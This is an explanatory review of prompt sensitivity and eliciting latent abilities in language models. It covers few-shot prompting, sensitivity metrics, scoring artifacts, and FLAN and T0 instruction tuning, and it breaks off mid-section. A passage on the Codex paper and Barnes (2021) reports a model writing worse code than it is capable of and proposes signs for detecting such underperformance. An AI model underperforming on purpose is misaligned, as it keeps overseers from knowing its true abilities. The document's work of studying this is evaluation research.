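# Training language models to be easier to prompt and to show their hidden abilities

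## Why a model can fail a task it is able to do

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text, much of it from the web. A prompt is the text a person gives the model.

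Results depend heavily on the prompt. The same model, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), can solve a problem under one wording and fail it under another that means the same thing. This prompt sensitivity is a nuisance for users and makes it harder to judge what a model can do, because a failure may come from the wording rather than the model's limits. Since 2020 researchers have tried to reduce these failures by training models further. Whether that can work depends on why the failures happen.

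### A prompt is text to continue

A base model handles a request like any other text, by predicting what would probably follow it in text like its training data. It answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation.

Take an invented case. Suppose that training has left a base model with the fact that the chemical symbol for tungsten is W. Someone types "What is the chemical symbol for tungsten?" and nothing more. Bare questions of this sort often stand in worksheets, so the model continues with "What is the chemical symbol for tin?" and then a question about lead. As a prediction this is reasonable. As an answer it is useless. Now the person puts three solved cases in front:

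```
What is the chemical symbol for gold? Au
What is the chemical symbol for iron? Fe
What is the chemical symbol for sodium? Na
What is the chemical symbol for tungsten?
```

Every earlier line ends in a symbol, and the model writes W.

A small calculation shows what changed. Let d stand for the kind of document that the prompt might come from. Then

P(W | prompt) = Σ P(d | prompt) × P(W | d, prompt), summed over every d.

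Say that the bare question has a 90% chance of coming from a worksheet or a forum post, where W almost never comes next, and a 10% chance of coming from an answer key, where this model would write W 95% of the time. The chance of W is then about 9.5%. If the three solved lines raise the probability of an answer key to 98%, the chance of W rises to about 93%. The 95% stayed where it was, and none of the added lines mentioned tungsten. (A real network need not compute any such sum. The formula only separates what the model knows from how it takes the prompt.)

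A prompt with no solved examples is called zero-shot, a prompt with one is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot. OpenAI's paper on its 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), compared all three on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, with no reference text to consult. GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The solved examples answer different questions from the one being asked, so they most likely helped by showing what sort of answer should follow. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the general process as a form of pattern completion.

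More examples do not always help, though. Gwern Branwen's essay *GPT 3* (2020) describes Reynolds and McDonell's finding that, for translation from French, OpenAI's ten-example prompt did worse than a prompt with only the labels "French:" and "English:" and no examples. This was apparently because the model treated the ten examples as a narrative to continue.

Output quality also depends on the kind of text the prompt resembles. A blog post, *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, kept the title and author of an imaginary story fixed and changed only the line above them. "Here is an award winning short story" led to more polished prose than "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". The evidence is weak, because there were only five stories for each wording and the person who judged them had predicted the ranking beforehand. But the result is what one should expect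 of a text predictor, since polished prose is an unlikely continuation of a prompt that looks like the work of a careless amateur.

### Three causes of failure

A model that fails the tungsten question may lack the ability. If its training text never linked tungsten with W, it will write something like "Tu", whether it is shown three solved examples or thirty. It may instead misread the task, as in the worksheet case. Or it may give the answer in an unusable form. For example, if it writes a paragraph on the history of the name "wolfram" with the W somewhere in the middle, a marking program that looks for a single letter will mark it wrong.

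Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting or by training. It can help when a model misreads the task or answers in an unusable form, but a model that lacks the ability needs teaching, which is training that gives it a new ability. A latent ability is one that does not appear under ordinary prompts but does appear with a better prompt, more samples or very little training.

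Actual failures are not always this easy to classify. Branwen traced most of GPT-3's errors to four sources: too little room for text, poor prompts, random sampling, and tokenization, which can hide letters and digits from the network. Sampling errors are easy to classify, because the model may give the right token a high probability and another token may still be drawn. Arithmetic errors are harder. GPT-3 could fail a simple problem when it had to answer at once but solve it when the prompt led it to write out the steps, so it had the ability only if writing out the steps is allowed. A claim that a model can do something should therefore specify the prompt, the number of samples, and how much room the model has to work in.

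### Changing the weights

Unlike a better prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example prompts paired with the responses the trainers want. The model learns to predict each response token by token, much as it earlier learned to predict web text. Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks, each stated as an instruction.

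In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own responses, without needing example responses to copy. Training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The trainers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons and use its scores as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches a known number or code passes a test.

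LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which numbers are trained, and it can be combined with any of these methods. It keeps a weight matrix M fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with M + BA. If M has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin matrices share an inner dimension of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

None of these definitions is enough to determine whether a given training run elicits an existing ability or teaches a new one. Branwen thought fine-tuning did both for GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor. It taught the model things it didn't know, and it kept the model on task. Without it, GPT-2 would begin a poem competently and then switch to a news article a few lines later. He thought GPT-3 already knew so much that the teaching mattered far less. He also guessed that fine-tuning on a collection of benchmark tasks together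 would work at least as well as finding the right prompt for each, with much less human effort.

### The problem as researchers put it in 2020 and 2021

Branwen's best-known sentence on the subject is that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A MetaFilter discussion, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), quoted it from Twitter on 18 July 2020. In the essay, he argues that one failed prompt shows little, because the prompt may be badly written, offer too few examples or run with poor sampling settings, and that what matters is whether any prompt works. He compares this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident. His evidence includes questions that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected as GPT-3 failures through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a fine-tuned version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay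 put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

Taken strictly, the remark means that no one can show a model is unable to do a task, because there is always another prompt to try. Using a correct answer as proof of ability also needs a safeguard against chance, since anyone who tries twenty prompts on a yes-or-no question will almost certainly get a correct answer even if the model is guessing. For parity, a task where the answer is 0 or 1, Branwen used a better method than sampling and looked directly at the probabilities of the two answers. They stayed almost exactly even however many examples he added, which is decent evidence that the examples had no effect.

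Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested one of the proposed fixes, a prompt that showed GPT-3 how to answer nonsense questions with "Yo be real". He added the option of saying "I don't know" and three more examples. GPT-3 then sometimes dismissed meaningful questions as nonsense, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. The new prompt was apparently not hiding knowledge in the "I don't know" cases, because when Davis ran some of those questions with the original prompt, which did not suggest that reply, GPT-3 got them wrong. But its dismissal of meaningful questions suggests that a prompt meant to bring out one ability may hide another.

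Branwen was writing about how to test a model. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, treated the same gap between what a model can do and what it does as a research problem. She used the example of health advice. GPT-3 had absorbed a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, and it seemed to her "smart enough" to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But when given a health question, it played "a strange improv game", continuing the prompt as some random internet user might. Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted researchers to find ways to draw out a model's full ability in areas like this one, where no simple formula can score an answer. She did not measure GPT-3's ability to give health advice, and presented her claim as an intuition with some suggestive support from prompting. One commenter worried that the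 problem would be too easy, since researchers could just fine-tune the model on expert medical advice. That might well produce good advice, but it wouldn't show whether GPT-3 already had the knowledge.

An experiment followed in July 2021 in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which presented Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. The paper defines "capable" in a way that does not depend on what the model does by default. A model is capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than the original training, or directly editing the network can get it to do the task using abilities already latent in it. A model also counts as capable of a task if it can do some other task that requires it. The paper calls a model misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, although it is capable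 of producing A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

Chen and colleagues took 158 short programming problems and wrote a subtly faulty solution to 30 of them. They showed Codex three solved problems before each new one, with either correct or faulty solutions, and ran the program it wrote to see whether it worked. Codex wrote worse code after faulty examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

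The results after correct examples show that Codex could write better code than it wrote after faulty ones. It is less certain that Codex could also tell what the user wanted, because the researchers assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to detect the instruction. They also considered whether the faulty code was unfamiliar input that threw the model off, in which case it might have been unable to write better code in that setting. They thought this unlikely because GitHub holds plenty of poor code and their bugs were of common kinds, such as off-by-one errors. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives the explanation that fits a base model best. Buggy code in the training data tends to precede more buggy code, so a better predictor imitates the bugs more faithfully. The larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after faulty examples, but the gap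 between their results after correct examples and after faulty ones was wider.

In *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, Barnes (2021), who co-wrote the Codex paper, asked others to look for the same pattern elsewhere and offered funding for the work. She proposed adapting the Codex test to trivia, with common misconceptions in the prompt instead of bugs. She also listed signs that a model is doing less than it can. One that is easy to apply is that its results improve markedly under a new prompt that would not have helped a human do the task. A discussion under the post raised a problem with the definition. Fine-tuning counts as evidence of an existing ability only if it is slight enough to add no knowledge, and a reply conceded that nobody had a precise criterion for "slight enough".

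### Two aims that can come apart

Someone who trains a model to be easier to prompt may want its results to depend less on wording, or may want it to show more of what it can do. These aims concern different quantities, although one training run can serve both and people often speak of them as one.

A model can be perfectly consistent across different wordings of a task and still fail it, by giving the same wrong answer to each. Suppose a model scores 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on a task under four wordings with the same meaning. Training that brings all four scores to 30% removes the sensitivity to wording but lowers the average from 50% to 30%. Training that brings them to 95%, 85%, 60% and 30% raises every score, but also widens the gap between the best and worst wordings from 60 points to 65.

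Some early tests of GPT-3 came close to that limit. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that, with an unlucky prompt, GPT-3 at temperature zero will return the same wrong answer every time, even when drawing several random answers and ranking them would almost always produce the right one. The commenter said that some of the failures critics were sharing had happened this way.

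## Measuring how much the wording matters

To measure whether training has made a model less sensitive to wording, a tester gives it the same problems in several wordings that mean the same thing. Each wording is usually a template, a fixed text with a gap for the problem. Running every problem through every template produces a grid of scores, with a row for each problem and a column for each template. The common measures summarize this grid in different ways, and two of them can give completely different results for the same grid.

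### The main measures

The simplest measure is the spread. The tester averages each column to get one score per template, then subtracts the lowest score from the highest. The standard deviation of these scores is roughly the typical distance between a template's score and the mean. The four scores of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in the earlier example have a spread of 60 points and a standard deviation of about 26. The standard deviation uses every template's score, while the spread depends on only two, and trying more templates can only widen the spread.

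Both measures average over the problems first. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, argues that this step discards much of what a tester wants to know. The smallest case that shows the trouble has two problems and two templates:

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | right | wrong |
| Problem 2 | wrong | right |
| Score | 50% | 50% |

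The two templates get the same score, so the spread and the standard deviation are both zero. Yet every answer depends on the wording, and a person who always uses template A will never get problem 2 solved.

To detect this, Sadrieh computes the variance within each row, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Problems 1 and 2 each have one score of 1 and one of 0, which gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for right-or-wrong scores. The local variance is the average of these variances over the problems, which here is 0.25.

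Sadrieh connects the two views with a pair of spans. The global span is the spread already described. The local span takes the best score minus the worst score for each problem separately, then averages over the problems. The global span can never be the larger of the two, because it has to pick one best template for the whole set, while the local span may pick a different one for every problem. The interaction fraction is

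interaction fraction = 1 − (global span / local span)

In the table, the global span is 0 and the local span is 1, so the fraction is 1. If template A had solved both problems and template B neither, both spans would be 1 and the fraction would be 0, although the local variance would still be 0.25. The fraction therefore shows the kind of sensitivity, and other measures are needed for the amount. When the fraction is near 0, the remedy is to find the good template and use it for everything, but no such template exists when the fraction is near 1.

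A remaining defect is that a model counts as stable when it fails a problem with every template. To correct for this, Sadrieh's preferred measure, the conditional local variance, leaves out problems that no template solves.

### Early measurements

In 2023 researchers usually tested a model with a single prompt format and rarely discussed the choice. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much that choice mattered in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates formats differing only in trivial ways, such as capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after a label, or whether the answer options are labeled with letters or Roman numerals. The instruction and the solved examples stayed the same, apart from changes to match the option labels. They drew ten formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice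 tasks.

The median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every setting of LLaMA-2, Meta's open model. The largest spread was 76 points, for the version with 13 billion parameters. The spread remained substantial with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning. These figures are lower bounds because each task was tested with only ten formats.

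Testing every format on every problem soon becomes expensive. The researchers' program, FormatSpread, spends half of a fixed budget searching for the best format and half searching for the worst, and at each step it favours the formats that have looked most extreme so far. It searched 320 formats per task on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for less than ten dollars a task on average. The median spread across these tasks was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56.

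Changing the prompt format could also reverse which of two models scored higher. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another format 14% of the time. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so testers could not solve the problem by agreeing on one good format for all models.

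Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested models on paraphrases of the same instructions. According to Sadrieh, the study covered more than 6.5 million test instances across 20 models and 39 tasks. Paraphrasing changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that one prompt per task is not enough, and that the right way to summarize the scores depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how robust a model is should average over many prompts, while someone building a product should compare each model under its own best prompt. Suppose one model scores 80%, 50% and 50% under three prompts and another scores 65% under all three. The second has the higher average, 65% against 60%, but a company that can fix its prompt in advance should choose the first.

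Both studies judged templates by their averages over a task. Sadrieh's thesis suggests that these averages hide much of the effect of wording. It fine-tuned four open base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, by several methods (compared in a later section) and tested them on eleven data sets not used in training. Each data set had 5 to 15 templates written by people. The interaction fraction averaged 54% across data sets and models, so a tester who compares only the average scores of the best and worst templates misses more than half of the local span.

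The fraction varied widely by task and model size. It was above 70% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and on ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to a passage, because a few templates did badly on almost every problem. It was also lower in the larger models, at 41% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen against 66% for the smallest one.

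The high values call for some caution. A model that is close to guessing also produces a high fraction, because its answers change from template to template even though no template is consistently better. The number of templates matters too, since a problem tested with fifteen templates has more chances to be answered correctly once and incorrectly once. But the number of templates can't be the whole explanation, because CB, another data set with fifteen, had fractions between 15% and 52%. Comparing fractions across data sets mixes these effects together, and the 54% figure describes small models after fine-tuning, so it may not hold elsewhere.

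### How scoring creates or hides sensitivity

All of these measures depend on right answers being marked as right. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that they often aren't, and that much of the reported sensitivity came from the marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, and scored them in two ways. The first was the conventional method, which for multiple-choice questions meant log-likelihood scoring, where a program counts the listed option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. In the second, the model wrote its answer freely, and another language model judged whether it matched the reference.

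On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template. Guessing would get 25%. The standard deviation was 28 points under log-likelihood scoring and half a point under the judge, where the average score was about 90%. The ranking of the models also varied less between templates under the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the models always finish in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

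The wording of the templates may explain this. Several tell the model to reply in a set sentence, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A program that compares the bare options directly after such a prompt is comparing continuations that the model has just been told not to write. Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, fit this explanation. The conventional scoring there already recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and it gave nearly the same stability as the judge. Better models cannot be the reason for the difference, because the standard deviation of an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, also fell from 14 points to 2 under the judge.

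This casts some doubt on the 2023 figures. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by ranking the valid options. Their alternative, matching the start of the model's output to the expected answer, is just as rigid and gave even larger spreads. However, their prompts included solved examples showing the expected form of an answer, which should have reduced the mismatch. It is unclear how much of the 7.5 points would remain if a judge scored the answers.

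Hua and colleagues go further and conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. Their own check by human markers supports a weaker claim. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this happened with Gemma-2's answers to 48% of the questions. As in the two-by-two table, the averages barely move even though individual answers change between right and wrong. Good marking removed most of the spread between templates, but for a person asking one question with one wording, whether the answer is right can still depend a good deal on that wording.

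Scoring methods can also hide sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh argues that this happens with forced choice, the family of methods that includes log-likelihood scoring, because the right option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others. A model might write the right answer under one wording and ramble without reaching an answer under another, yet get full marks both times. Because people who use a model get the text it writes, Sadrieh mainly scores generated text, using Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. However, Rouge-L gives a lower score to a correct answer phrased differently from the reference, a problem Hua and colleagues also raised, and this may account for some of the local variance in Sadrieh's thesis.

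In Jaekeol Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, the scoring method changes the verdict on a training run. The task came from product search. Given a query and a product, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family had to reply "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", under ten wordings of the instruction. Choi fine-tuned the model with one wording, and separately with another, and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across all ten:

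| Scoring | Before | Trained on wording 1 | Trained on wording 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

With free generation, both training runs appear to have made the model more sensitive to wording. With forced choice, one run made it slightly less sensitive and the other barely changed its sensitivity. Average accuracy rose by one or two points under either method. More than 99.8% of the generated replies were valid labels, so bad formatting can't explain why the two methods disagree about sensitivity.

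The differences are only a few thousandths, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for this comparison, so it is weak evidence that free generation generally shows more sensitivity. It is better evidence that a small reported change in sensitivity may come from the scoring method. Taken together with Hua and colleagues' results, forced choice seems to err in both directions. It exaggerates sensitivity when the listed options do not fit the reply that the template asks for, and it hides sensitivity when the model's free writing goes wrong but its ranking of the options stays the same.

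### How sensitive recent models are

The broadest recent comparison is Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which covers 50 open models, up to the Qwen3 generation. It looks inside the prediction instead of at accuracy. The researchers mask words of a question in every combination and record how the model's log-odds for the right answer change. From this they calculate an effect for each group of words that acts jointly. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together push towards the meaning "beginner". They then change the template in trivial ways, such as letter case, and calculate how far each sizeable effect moves relative to its average size. A score of 0 would mean no change and 2 is the maximum. (These interactions are between words, and have nothing to do with Sadrieh's interaction between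 templates and problems.)

Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models scored lower than the base models they came from, and within a family larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were more sensitive than ordinary models in the same family. Solved examples in the prompt helped, and for most models the first example helped most.

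These scores do not convert into accuracy points. Many of the word effects shifted even when the model's answer stayed the same, and those shifts matter little to a user. The score is still relevant, because it falls as the share of unchanged answers rises. Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning for the difference from base models, but some of the finished models they compared, including the Llama-2 chat models, had also been through RLHF, which may explain part of the difference.

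Larger models' ordinary scores also vary less with wording, at least within one family. On a passage-ranking task scored from 0 to 1, before any fine-tuning of his own, Choi found standard deviations across ten paraphrases of 0.091, 0.033 and 0.013 for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found a slight rise in the older Llama-2 family, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter chat model to 0.156 for the 70-billion one. According to Sadrieh's account of that study, the larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

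Hua and colleagues' human check again provides the most useful figures for commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025, scored 96% on ARC-Challenge, which left little room for variation, and its standard deviations were about half a point. On harder benchmarks, the wording changed whether its answer was right for 12% of questions in SimpleQA (short factual questions), 34% in NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and 32% in MATH. The MATH figure overstates the effect of wording, because the solved examples changed along with the template. GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even when it was new and is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these percentages may not apply to them.

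Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, gave Alibaba's Qwen-plus eleven versions of each of 12,000 instructions and had another model score the responses. Instructions with a higher average score had a lower standard deviation across their versions, and a straight line accounts for 70% of the variation. Part of this relationship, which Xie and colleagues call a scaling law, is arithmetic. If ten versions score 90 and the eleventh scores 40, the low score lowers the mean from 90 to about 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 15. Some of the rewrites also added irrelevant background, vague conditions or typing errors, so the result is not about wording alone.

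None of this gives a user a rule for choosing words. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) found that being polite to a model sometimes improved its results and sometimes worsened them, as did restricting the form of the answer. They also found that the standard chosen for passing a benchmark had a large effect on how well a model appeared to do. They warned that it is hard to know in advance whether an approach will help with a particular question, which is what one would expect from a high interaction fraction.

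### What a fair test of a training change needs

The test wordings must not appear in training. In Choi's product-search experiment, each training wording was also one of the ten test wordings, and it had the highest accuracy of the ten in all four trained results. That alone raises the standard deviation. Leaving the training wording out of the published averages reverses one of the findings. For the model trained on wording 1, the standard deviation under free generation then falls from about 0.012 to about 0.008 instead of rising. For the model trained on wording 10, it still rises, from about 0.012 to 0.015.

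The wordings must also specify the same task. In a public collection of templates, Sadrieh found one that read "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and had "other location" as the expected reply. No model could guess that label from the prompt, so the template lowers the worst score and inflates the spread regardless of the model's abilities. Sadrieh removed it, along with templates that changed the task.

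A tester should keep the score of every problem under every template, because a steady model and the one in the two-by-two table can have the same averages. The scoring method has to stay the same before and after training, and should preferably grade the text the model writes. When decoding, Sadrieh and Hua and colleagues always took the most probable token, so that random variation from sampling could not be mistaken for an effect of wording. With differences as small as Choi's, the test also needs a confidence interval.

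Every measure of consistency should be reported with accuracy, because a model can become more consistent by being wrong every time, and it can become less consistent by improving. Suppose that a model fails a problem under all ten templates before training and solves it under five of them afterwards. Its variance on that problem rises from 0 to 0.25, the maximum, although no user is worse off and half of them now get the right answer. Restricting the measure to solvable problems doesn't fix this, because the problem only counts as solvable after training.

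## FLAN and T0: instruction tuning on many tasks

Branwen guessed in 2020 that fine-tuning a model on many benchmark tasks could replace the search for a good prompt. This left open how the model would handle a task outside the collection. In the autumn of 2021, two groups tested whether a model trained on many tasks, each stated as an instruction, would carry out a new kind of task from its instruction, without solved examples. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) presented FLAN, which Google made from LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) presented T0, an 11-billion-parameter model from BigScience, an open research project with about 600 participants.

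### Turning datasets into instructions

Both groups started from datasets that other researchers had labelled. The Google group took 62 of them and wrote ten templates for each. Up to three turned the task around, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. BigScience collected templates from 36 contributors, who had few rules to follow. The main one was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should understand the prompt.

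The pair of sentences below comes from a dataset that BigScience used for testing. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. One template produces

```
Given The taxpayer met with the accountant to get help filing taxes. Should we assume that "The accountant sought help filing taxes." is true? Yes or no?
```

and the right reply is "No". (The software pastes the sentence in unchanged, hence "Given The".) Another template produces

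```
The taxpayer met with the accountant to get help filing taxes.
Question: The accountant sought help filing taxes. True or False?
```

and the right reply is now "False". A template therefore sets the form of the answer as well as the wording of the question. FLAN's classification prompts also ended with a list of the permitted answers. Without the list, a model might spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", and "no" could win by default.

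The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of all the datasets. For FLAN, it took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

The test depended on holding out whole types of task from training. If a model trains on one set of film reviews and then classifies another, the result shows only that it can repeat a familiar task. So before testing FLAN on inference (whether one statement follows from another), Wei and colleagues removed every inference dataset from the training mixture, along with the datasets on spotting paraphrases, which they considered too similar. They did a separate training run for each type of task they tested. BigScience trained a single model and held out four types: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing a sentence or story, and telling apart the senses of a word. What counts as a new task is partly a matter of judgement, and BigScience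 kept the paraphrase datasets in, reasoning that a paraphrase has to follow in both directions and an inference in only one.

### Results against GPT-3 and against the base model

FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had solved examples in its prompt, and on 10 datasets when only GPT-3 had them. These counts use the template that did best on a separate set of labelled questions, so a user without such questions might get worse results. T0, with about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets, based on T0's median score across templates.

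The table shows accuracy in percent on prompts without solved examples. FLAN's scores are means over templates, and T0's are medians. RTE, CB and ANLI are inference datasets. In StoryCloze, the model chooses the right ending to a story, and in Winogrande, it chooses which of two nouns a sentence refers to.

| Dataset | Guessing | GPT-3 | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.0 | 63.5 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
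| CB | 33.3 | 46.4 | 64.1 | 78.6 |
| ANLI (third round) | 33.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 | 42.4 |
| StoryCloze | 50.0 | 83.2 | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| Winogrande | 50.0 | 70.2 | 67.3 | 60.5 |

GPT-3 is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of instruction tuning because FLAN started from a different model, LaMDA-PT. That model scored 73.3% on RTE before instruction tuning, so the tuning added 5 points there, rather than the 15 points that separate FLAN from GPT-3.

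On TriviaQA, the quiz questions from the GPT-3 tests, FLAN's base model LaMDA-PT got 18.4% right with no examples and 55.1% with ten. FLAN got 55.0% with no examples, though its tuning included no quizzes of this kind. The facts were evidently in the base model already, since ten examples about other questions were enough to bring them out. The tuning seems to have replaced those examples, which makes this a fairly clear case of elicitation.

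The pattern is different for natural language inference. On the first round of ANLI, the base model scored 39.6% without examples and 39.0% with five, while FLAN scored 47.7% without any. Instruction tuning may have taught the model a skill that carried over from the training tasks, or it may have brought out an ability that five examples did not, but we can't tell which from these scores.

Instruction tuning did little for tasks already framed as text to continue. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution, many of which are phrased as unfinished sentences. Instructions could even hurt T0, whose median accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed them.

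### Tasks, templates and model size

The Google group varied the training mixture to see what the gains depended on. Scores on three held-out task types rose as the number of training task types went from one to seven, with no sign of levelling off, although the sentiment datasets added almost nothing. Using four datasets of each type instead of one raised scores by almost 10%. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference. This surprised the researchers, who had written ten to keep the model from overfitting to one wording.

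The instructions in FLAN's training data improved its results. On four held-out types of task, FLAN averaged 55.2. A version trained on the same data with only the dataset's name before each input averaged 46.6 when it later received instructions, and a version trained on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3. So besides practicing many tasks, the model had to learn to connect a task's description with the task.

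BigScience ran the more careful experiment on templates, because it measured how much scores varied between templates as well as the typical score. It trained versions of T0 with different numbers of templates per dataset and tested each version on the same held-out datasets under several wordings. For every dataset it recorded the median accuracy and the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the scores. A single template that does very badly can greatly widen the gap between the best and worst scores, but not the interquartile range.

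Averaged over the eleven datasets, the published median scores rise from 43% for the base model to 57% with one template per dataset, 60% with an average of 5.7, and 63% with an average of 8.0. The last step added templates that reversed the task. Most of the gain came with the first template, so the result agrees with FLAN's more than the two groups' conclusions suggest.

Training on one template per dataset did not reliably reduce the variation in performance between wordings. Increasing the number of templates from one to an average of 5.7 per dataset narrowed the range on 7 of the 11 evaluation datasets, and a further increase to 8.0 narrowed it on 8 of them. This is moderate evidence that training on varied templates makes a model less sensitive to wording on tasks it has never trained on.

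Adding datasets did not have the same effect. BigScience compared T0, trained on 39 datasets, with versions trained on 49 and 55. Going from 39 to 49 narrowed the range on only one of five inference datasets, and going from 49 to 55 narrowed it on two. Sometimes the range widened because a few templates stayed bad while the others improved. The full results also show that median accuracy fell on three of the five datasets between 39 and 49, including from 81% to 65% on RTE, although Sanh and colleagues write that it rose on all five at each step. With 55 datasets, the median was higher on all five than with 39.

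Neither group showed that its finished model was less sensitive to wording than the base model. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT only with the prompts written for GPT-3, so its variation across FLAN's templates is unknown. FLAN's scores still varied a lot on some datasets, with a standard deviation between templates of 7.9 points on RTE and 14.7 on CB, though CB has only 56 test questions. BigScience ran GPT-3 on RTE with T0's ten prompts. OpenAI's own prompt scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0% and an interquartile range of 1.3 points. The range was this narrow only because GPT-3 was close to guessing under nearly every wording.

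The two groups also disagreed about small models. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and found that instruction tuning improved performance on new tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but hurt it at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning about forty training tasks used up a small model's capacity. But T0, with 11 billion parameters, gained a lot from instruction tuning. A 3-billion-parameter version stayed at chance on ANLI but scored 85% on StoryCloze, compared with 49% for the untuned 11-billion-parameter model.

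Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations. T0's base model, a version of Google's T5, was first trained to fill in missing stretches of text, which may be a better preparation than predicting the next token. BigScience's templates also varied more in length and creativity. In one, the administrator of a question-and-answer website asks whether two posts can be merged. Neither group tested these explanations. The 8-billion threshold is best read as specific to one family of models and one training mixture.

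### Valid instructions that the models had not seen

The templates in these tests came from the same people, or the same kind of exercise, as the templates in training, but ordinary users write their own. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write the instructions they would use for a set of benchmark tasks, and collected 319. They compared these with instructions for the same type of task from each model's training data. The test questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 14 tasks in BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark.

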